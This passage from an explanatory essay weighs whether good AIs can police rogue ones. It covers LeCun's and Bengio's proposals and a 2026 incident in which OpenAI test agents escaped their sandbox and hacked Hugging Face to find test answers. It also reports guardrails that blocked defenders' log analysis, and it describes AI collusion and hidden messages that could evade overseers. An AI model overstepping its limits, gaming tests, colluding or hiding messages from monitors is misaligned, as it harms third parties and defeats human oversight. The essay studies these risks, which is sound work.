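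Real systems would fall somewhere in between. Developers often use similar methods and data, and many products are built on the same few open-weight models. Users can adapt their copies to different languages and values, which is the variety LeCun hopes for, but two assistants with opposite politics may still miss the same problems because of their shared original training. Open release can therefore increase the number of AIs much faster than the number of independent judgements.

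AIs might also cooperate with the systems they are supposed to watch. Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025) argue in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* that agents that are safe individually can be unsafe together. They may collude secretly or divide an attack into steps that each look harmless. Even an overseer who reads every message may be unable to detect this, because agents can hide information in ordinary-looking text. The paper mainly discusses threats that are possible in principle and acknowledges that many have not been widely observed.

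AIs that wanted to conspire would have to find and trust one another, and a human investigator could pose as a fellow conspirator. Different designs and conflicting goals would make conspiring harder. LeCun's argument requires only that some AIs stay loyal, provided they are strong enough to win or can warn people in time.

### A balance that leaves people out

Even AIs that checked one another might not protect people. Two evenly matched systems could damage power grids, hospitals and communications while fighting. They could also settle their differences at people's expense, much as Britain, France, Germany and Italy agreed in 1938 to give part of Czechoslovakia to Germany without including Czechoslovakia in the talks. A world with several rival AIs would still be safer than one with a single rogue AI and no rivals, but people would need some power over the AIs, or AIs that were on their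 side.

LeCun expects AIs to be on people's side because engineers will build them that way. He argues that intelligence does not bring a drive to dominate, citing orangutans, which are nearly as smart as people but are not social and lack the drive. He also expects the machines' objectives to include guardrails. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he described two, which are to obey humans and to refuse orders that would hurt other humans.

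LeCun does not claim that engineers will get these guardrails right the first time. He compared the work to developing jet engines, which became extremely reliable through decades of refinement, without any general proof of safety. When an AI did something unexpected, its makers would correct the guardrail and carry on. This is a reasonable way to build machines when failures are visible and limited. In 2019, Bengio worried that mistakes by more powerful systems would do more damage and leave less time to react.

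Russell's coffee robot is also a problem for the orangutan argument, because the robot disables a human even though it has no drive to dominate. LeCun replied that only a very foolish engineer would leave out the safeguards, and that people can change a machine's objective when problems appear. As an example, he said Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell thought this proved his point, because capable engineers had given the wrong objective to a system that reached billions of people. The example supports both of them to some extent. Facebook did change the objective, but only after using it on a huge number of people, and its software was not trying to prevent the change.

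Steven Byrnes, a researcher who works on how to give brain-like AI safe motives, examined the design LeCun proposed in 2022. The design has a fixed component that scores how good or bad a situation is for the machine, based on things such as curiosity, low battery power and the joy of nearby humans. Byrnes argues that the first two could give the machine reasons to seek control over its surroundings, so that nobody could leave it bored or without power. The third might not make it kind, because a machine that scored well whenever people looked happy could raise its score by drugging them.

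*H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* replies that changes to the design might solve these problems. Byrnes thinks a solution probably exists, since human brains sometimes produce kind people. But he points out that good AIs can't stop bad ones if nobody yet knows how to make a powerful AI good. He especially worries that researchers might discover, and perhaps publish, a way to build powerful self-interested AI before they find a way to build a friendly one, so that the good AIs LeCun is counting on would come too late to police it.

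### Bengio's supervised defenders

Bengio also wants good AIs to defend people against rogue ones, but he would not give everyone the means to build these defensive AIs. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, Bengio (2023) argues that laws to prevent rogue AI will have gaps, so humanity needs a "Plan B", and that people facing an enemy smarter than themselves would need help that is smarter too. He proposes a network of nonprofit laboratories in several democracies. They would be mostly publicly funded, independent of any single government and banned from using their AI for military or economic dominance.

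The laboratories would share their progress with one another but keep their defensive methods secret from everyone else. Bengio expects people to build rogue AIs from the latest published research, so he thinks defenders can stay ahead only by not publishing everything. LeCun expects openness to keep the good side ahead. The two therefore disagree far more about publication than about the need for good AI. If one laboratory produced a rogue AI by accident, the others would have several AIs at least as capable to use against it. This applies LeCun's argument on a much smaller scale and adds supervision.

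Bengio warns that letting only a few laboratories work on the most dangerous systems could give their leaders too much power, so he wants several countries involved and an umbrella organisation to set common rules. But his plan has its own weak points. Secrecy would keep outside researchers from finding flaws in the defences, and laboratories that shared all their methods might make the same mistakes. Governments would also have to keep funding AI that they had promised not to use against their rivals.

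In 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit that is trying to build a different kind of guard. *Introducing LawZero* describes a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. Before another AI acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause harm, and the system would block the action if that probability was too high.

This would avoid much of the problem with armed guards, because the Scientist AI would have general knowledge but no weapons or plans of its own. It would still have to recognise harmful plans made up of harmless-looking steps, and people would have to decide how much risk to accept. It could stop only AIs whose operators had connected them to it. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without this check, and if that model went rogue, stopping it would still require a guard that can act.

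## What has happened when AI was used to defend against AI?

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the company used AI to find out what the agents had done. It was one of the first documented intrusions in which AI worked on both sides.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

The agents got into Hugging Face's servers on Saturday 11 July and had spread to several groups of internal machines by Sunday, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that a language model helped detect the break-in by sorting security alerts to separate real threats from noise, and that several signals together exposed it. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a member of staff within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests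 the response that weekend was slower.

To learn what the intruders had done, staff first sent the attack logs to leading hosted models. The providers' guardrails blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands and the guardrails could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, identifies the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Claude Fable.

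Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines. Agents built on the model went through more than 17,000 recorded events. They reconstructed the timeline, listed the credentials the intruders had touched and separated real damage from decoys. This took hours rather than the days Hugging Face would have expected. Hugging Face mentions GLM-5.2 only for this later analysis, though some press reports also credited it with detecting the attack.

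When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it did not know whose agents were responsible. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. It had reduced its models' usual refusals and was testing how well they could hack in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI had never planned to release.

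About 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face directly over six days, according to an investigation by METR, an independent AI evaluator (*Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*, Washington Examiner, 2026). OpenAI's security monitoring did not prompt an investigation of the agents until 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack. OpenAI had also missed or failed to act on several earlier warnings (*OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, Axios, 2026).

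Advocates of open AI can fairly count this as a success for defensive AI. The defenders used a weaker model than those behind the attack, as defenders relying on open-weight models often must, because these usually trail the best closed ones. GLM-5.2 was reportedly about as good as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while the attackers included the newer GPT-5.6 Sol and the research model, which OpenAI called even more capable. However, the defenders used GLM-5.2 to read the record of an attack, which is easier than stopping one.

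The case looks much less like the AI police LeCun described. Hugging Face's AI raised the alarm and investigated, but only after the attackers had got in, and it did not take them down. People closed the security hole, removed the attackers, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced stolen credentials. The attacking models also came from a leading American laboratory, the kind of well-funded developer that LeCun's argument relies on to build the good AI.

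Hugging Face was lucky that the agents attacking it were looking for test answers. The company found no sign that they had tampered with its public models. If they had used the same access to destroy data, they could have done far more damage before anyone removed them.

### How advocates and critics read the case

Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, thinks the incident shows why defenders need open models. He told Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, that a company under attack can't have its tools refusing to examine malicious code or its account flagged as suspicious. "Open models let us do that work without asking anyone's permission", he said. His business depends on open models, but his staff had just had this problem.

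Andrew Ng, the AI researcher who founded DeepLearning.AI, argues more broadly in *When Guardrails Go Wrong* (2026) that open-weight models make cyberdefence easier and therefore increase safety. He would keep guardrails against clearly criminal requests, but he compares AI to a hammer, whose safety depends mostly on how people use it. The comparison works for misuse but does not fit this intrusion well, because nobody at OpenAI had told the models to attack Hugging Face.

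Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". But David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, treated it as such an argument and said there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models would perform.

One reason for limits is that attackers can use the same open-weight models and sometimes strip out their guardrails, as Perrigo (2026) notes in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*. Delangue answers that attackers already use agents and ignore guardrails, so defenders need the same abilities. That is true of attackers who already have a capable model, but an open release also equips people who would otherwise have had only a guarded one. A single successful defence does not show how many such people there are.

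In response to the incident, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he would not support a ban on open-weight models. He wants governments to test all models above a certain capability level before release, whether open or closed. Dozens of companies, led by the chipmaker Nvidia, responded by forming an alliance to build open AI tools for cyberdefence.

LeCun blamed OpenAI's engineering. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that such incidents were "totally preventable" because the test environments were "leaky and horribly designed". He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do".

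LeCun is right that better isolation would probably have prevented the intrusion. But OpenAI had asked the agents to solve hacking problems inside a test, and it judged their actions misaligned with that task. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack on Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized". Many kept attacking even though they had found the correct answers days earlier, because they wrongly believed that the grader required more. Moreover, LeCun's remedy here is containment by people rather than good AI defeating bad AI.

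### Would vetted access have been enough?

Companies that host models can lift some safeguards against hacking for security professionals they approve. By May 2026 Anthropic had started a Cyber Verification Program to do this, and OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to a similar program after the intrusion. If Hugging Face's staff had held suitable approval beforehand, the guardrails would probably not have stopped them.

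But organisations have to get approval before an attack, and many don't think about it until they need it. Hugging Face advises other defenders to prepare for incidents by choosing and checking a capable model they can run themselves.

Vetted access would also not have kept the logs private. Hugging Face would have had to send them, including the working credentials they contained, to another company during the break-in. One of the obvious companies to ask was OpenAI, whose models had broken in. OpenAI might have recognised its own agents sooner from the logs, but a victim could reasonably hesitate to give evidence to a company that might be responsible.

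Defenders can also lose access to a hosted model. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to block distribution of two Anthropic models after reports that users could get around one model's guardrails against hacking. Defenders who had downloaded an open-weight model would not lose access this way.

A company that prepares in advance and trusts its provider would avoid most of the difficulty Hugging Face had by getting vetted access. An open-weight model is a valuable backup for everyone else. GLM-5.2 was good enough, so the backup doesn't have to be the most powerful model available. This weakens the case for publishing the weights of the strongest systems.

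### Two ways of arming defenders

Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives selected defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview. It began on 7 April 2026, three months before the intrusion, with about 50 organisations. On 2 June, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was adding about 150 more.

The model found flaws faster than people could deal with them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. The update gave no total for the flaws the partners had fixed.

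Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, which have public code and often depend on volunteers. Human reviewers checked 1,752 of the flaws that the model had rated high or critical, and confirmed that 90.6% were real and 62.4% deserved that rating. By then Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had patched 75 of them, or 14%. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

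The security specialist Bruce Schneier (2026) was suspicious, complaining in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic would not release the details. Anthropic replied to the first complaint partly by saying that it was too early, since maintainers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public. It replied to the second by arguing that publishing details of unpatched flaws would help attackers. This is a good reason for secrecy, but the secrecy prevents outsiders from checking much of the programme's record.

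By November, Anthropic's public figures listed 37,966 findings, of which only 217 were marked as fixed, according to the security company VulnCheck in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes.

These numbers make the fix rate look worse than it was, because most of the 37,966 were unchecked candidates that no maintainer had yet received. *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that Anthropic had disclosed 5,087 flaws by 2 November, so the 217 fixes covered about 4% of those. On 30 November, *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported 629 confirmed patches for the same number of disclosed flaws, or about 12%. Some of that rise may come from confirming older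 patches. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the public list also leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products.

Organisations seem to patch much faster when they own the code. Business customers used a publicly available Claude model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, and Anthropic says it has fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Volunteers who maintain open-source software can't assign more staff to the work. Defenders had about five months between the start of Glasswing and Z.ai's release of a model comparable to Mythos Preview, but many could not make full use of this head start. Most of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported were probably still unpatched when Z.ai's model came out.

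Hugging Face argued for a different approach in *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) on 21 April, two weeks after Glasswing began. The paper attributes Mythos's results to a whole system, made up of the model, computing power, security tools and the freedom to act. Smaller models in systems built by security experts might therefore do similar work more cheaply. The paper divides defence into finding a flaw, verifying it, coordinating a response and distributing the patch. In closed software one company has to do all of this, while an open community can share the work.

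The essay also argues that secrecy protects closed software less than it used to, because AI is getting better at working out how a program functions without its source code. It recommends agents that run on an organisation's own machines and need human approval for certain steps. The Hugging Face intrusion later supported the case for running agents locally.

Glasswing's delays arose when volunteers had to verify and patch flaws, which weakens the claim that open communities can share the work. In October, Anthropic acknowledged in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it had found over 29,000 candidate flaws but that people had reviewed only about 6,000. Giving every maintainer the same model would let more people look for flaws, but it would not by itself provide more reviewers and could lengthen the backlog. Open models would help more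 if they could also check reports and write reliable patches.

### The cost of patching quickly

Defenders can shorten their exposure by installing patches faster, but a hurried patch can itself break a system. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws in November 2026, nearly 20 times as many as in November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). A security executive told Reuters, which supplied the article, that emergency patches now go into core systems within hours, often without full testing.

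Installing more patches raises the chance that at least one will break something important, even if each patch is as reliable as before. Suppose one patch in 1,000 causes such a failure, and that failures are independent. An organisation that installs 60 patches has about a 6% chance of at least one failure. If it installs 1,200, the chance is about 70%.

Technology outages in November 2026 may partly reflect this problem. The clearest case is the US National Security Agency, which lost an internal network for classified information on 17 November. AI had recently helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said some systems did "not come back up" after the resulting patches, as Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*. The agency said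 the failure happened during routine maintenance.

Outages at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the Federal Aviation Administration in the same month had various causes, so they should not all be blamed on AI or on security patches. Officials found no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the outages.

Defenders can limit the damage by patching the most dangerous flaws first. A researcher at VulnCheck counted 100,000 publicly disclosed flaws in 2026. Attackers were known to have used 1,363 of them, or about 1.4%. But defenders do not know in advance which flaws attackers will use, and AI makes it easier to use more of them.

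Specialists disagree about whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told the Associated Press that AI was better at exploiting flaws than at fixing them. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, called AI a more "valuable friend" to defenders. She is now a partner at Andreessen's firm, which invests in AI.

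### Evidence from biology

Biology has no counterpart to the Hugging Face case, and most of the research covers only how much AI helps attackers. In January 2024, LeCun relied on a study the RAND Corporation published that month, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*. For the study, Christopher Mouton, Caleb Lucas and Ella Guest had small teams of researchers play attackers planning a biological attack. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had a language model. Each team had seven weeks, with up to 80 hours of work per member, and experts then judged whether its plan could succeed.

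The plans made with AI were not significantly better. LeCun described the result correctly, but the study was too small to rule out a moderate effect, and it tested planning with 2023 models. The researchers warned that they had not measured how far those models were from being useful to an attacker.

By 2025 AI models had become much better at answering questions about laboratory work. On the *Virology Capabilities Test*, a set of difficult practical questions, expert virologists averaged about 22% in their own specialities, and OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44%. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people who have basic scientific training make biological weapons.

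*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a much smaller effect in a trial with real laboratory work. The trial randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or both the internet and AI. Over eight weeks, about 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet-only group completed the main series of tasks, which is not a statistically significant difference. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. A model can therefore answer questions well without making a beginner competent in the laboratory, though by December 2026 the models in this trial were more than a year old.

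None of these studies measured how much AI helps people detect an outbreak or develop a vaccine, so they cannot show which side gains more. They still matter for the choice between open and hosted models, because if a test gives a worrying result after release, only the provider of a hosted model can add safeguards for every user.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio chaired and a large international group of experts wrote, notes that several developers added safeguards in 2025 for the same reason as Anthropic. It also says it is uncertain whether AI will help cyberattackers or defenders more. The report came out in February 2026, before Glasswing and the Hugging Face intrusion.
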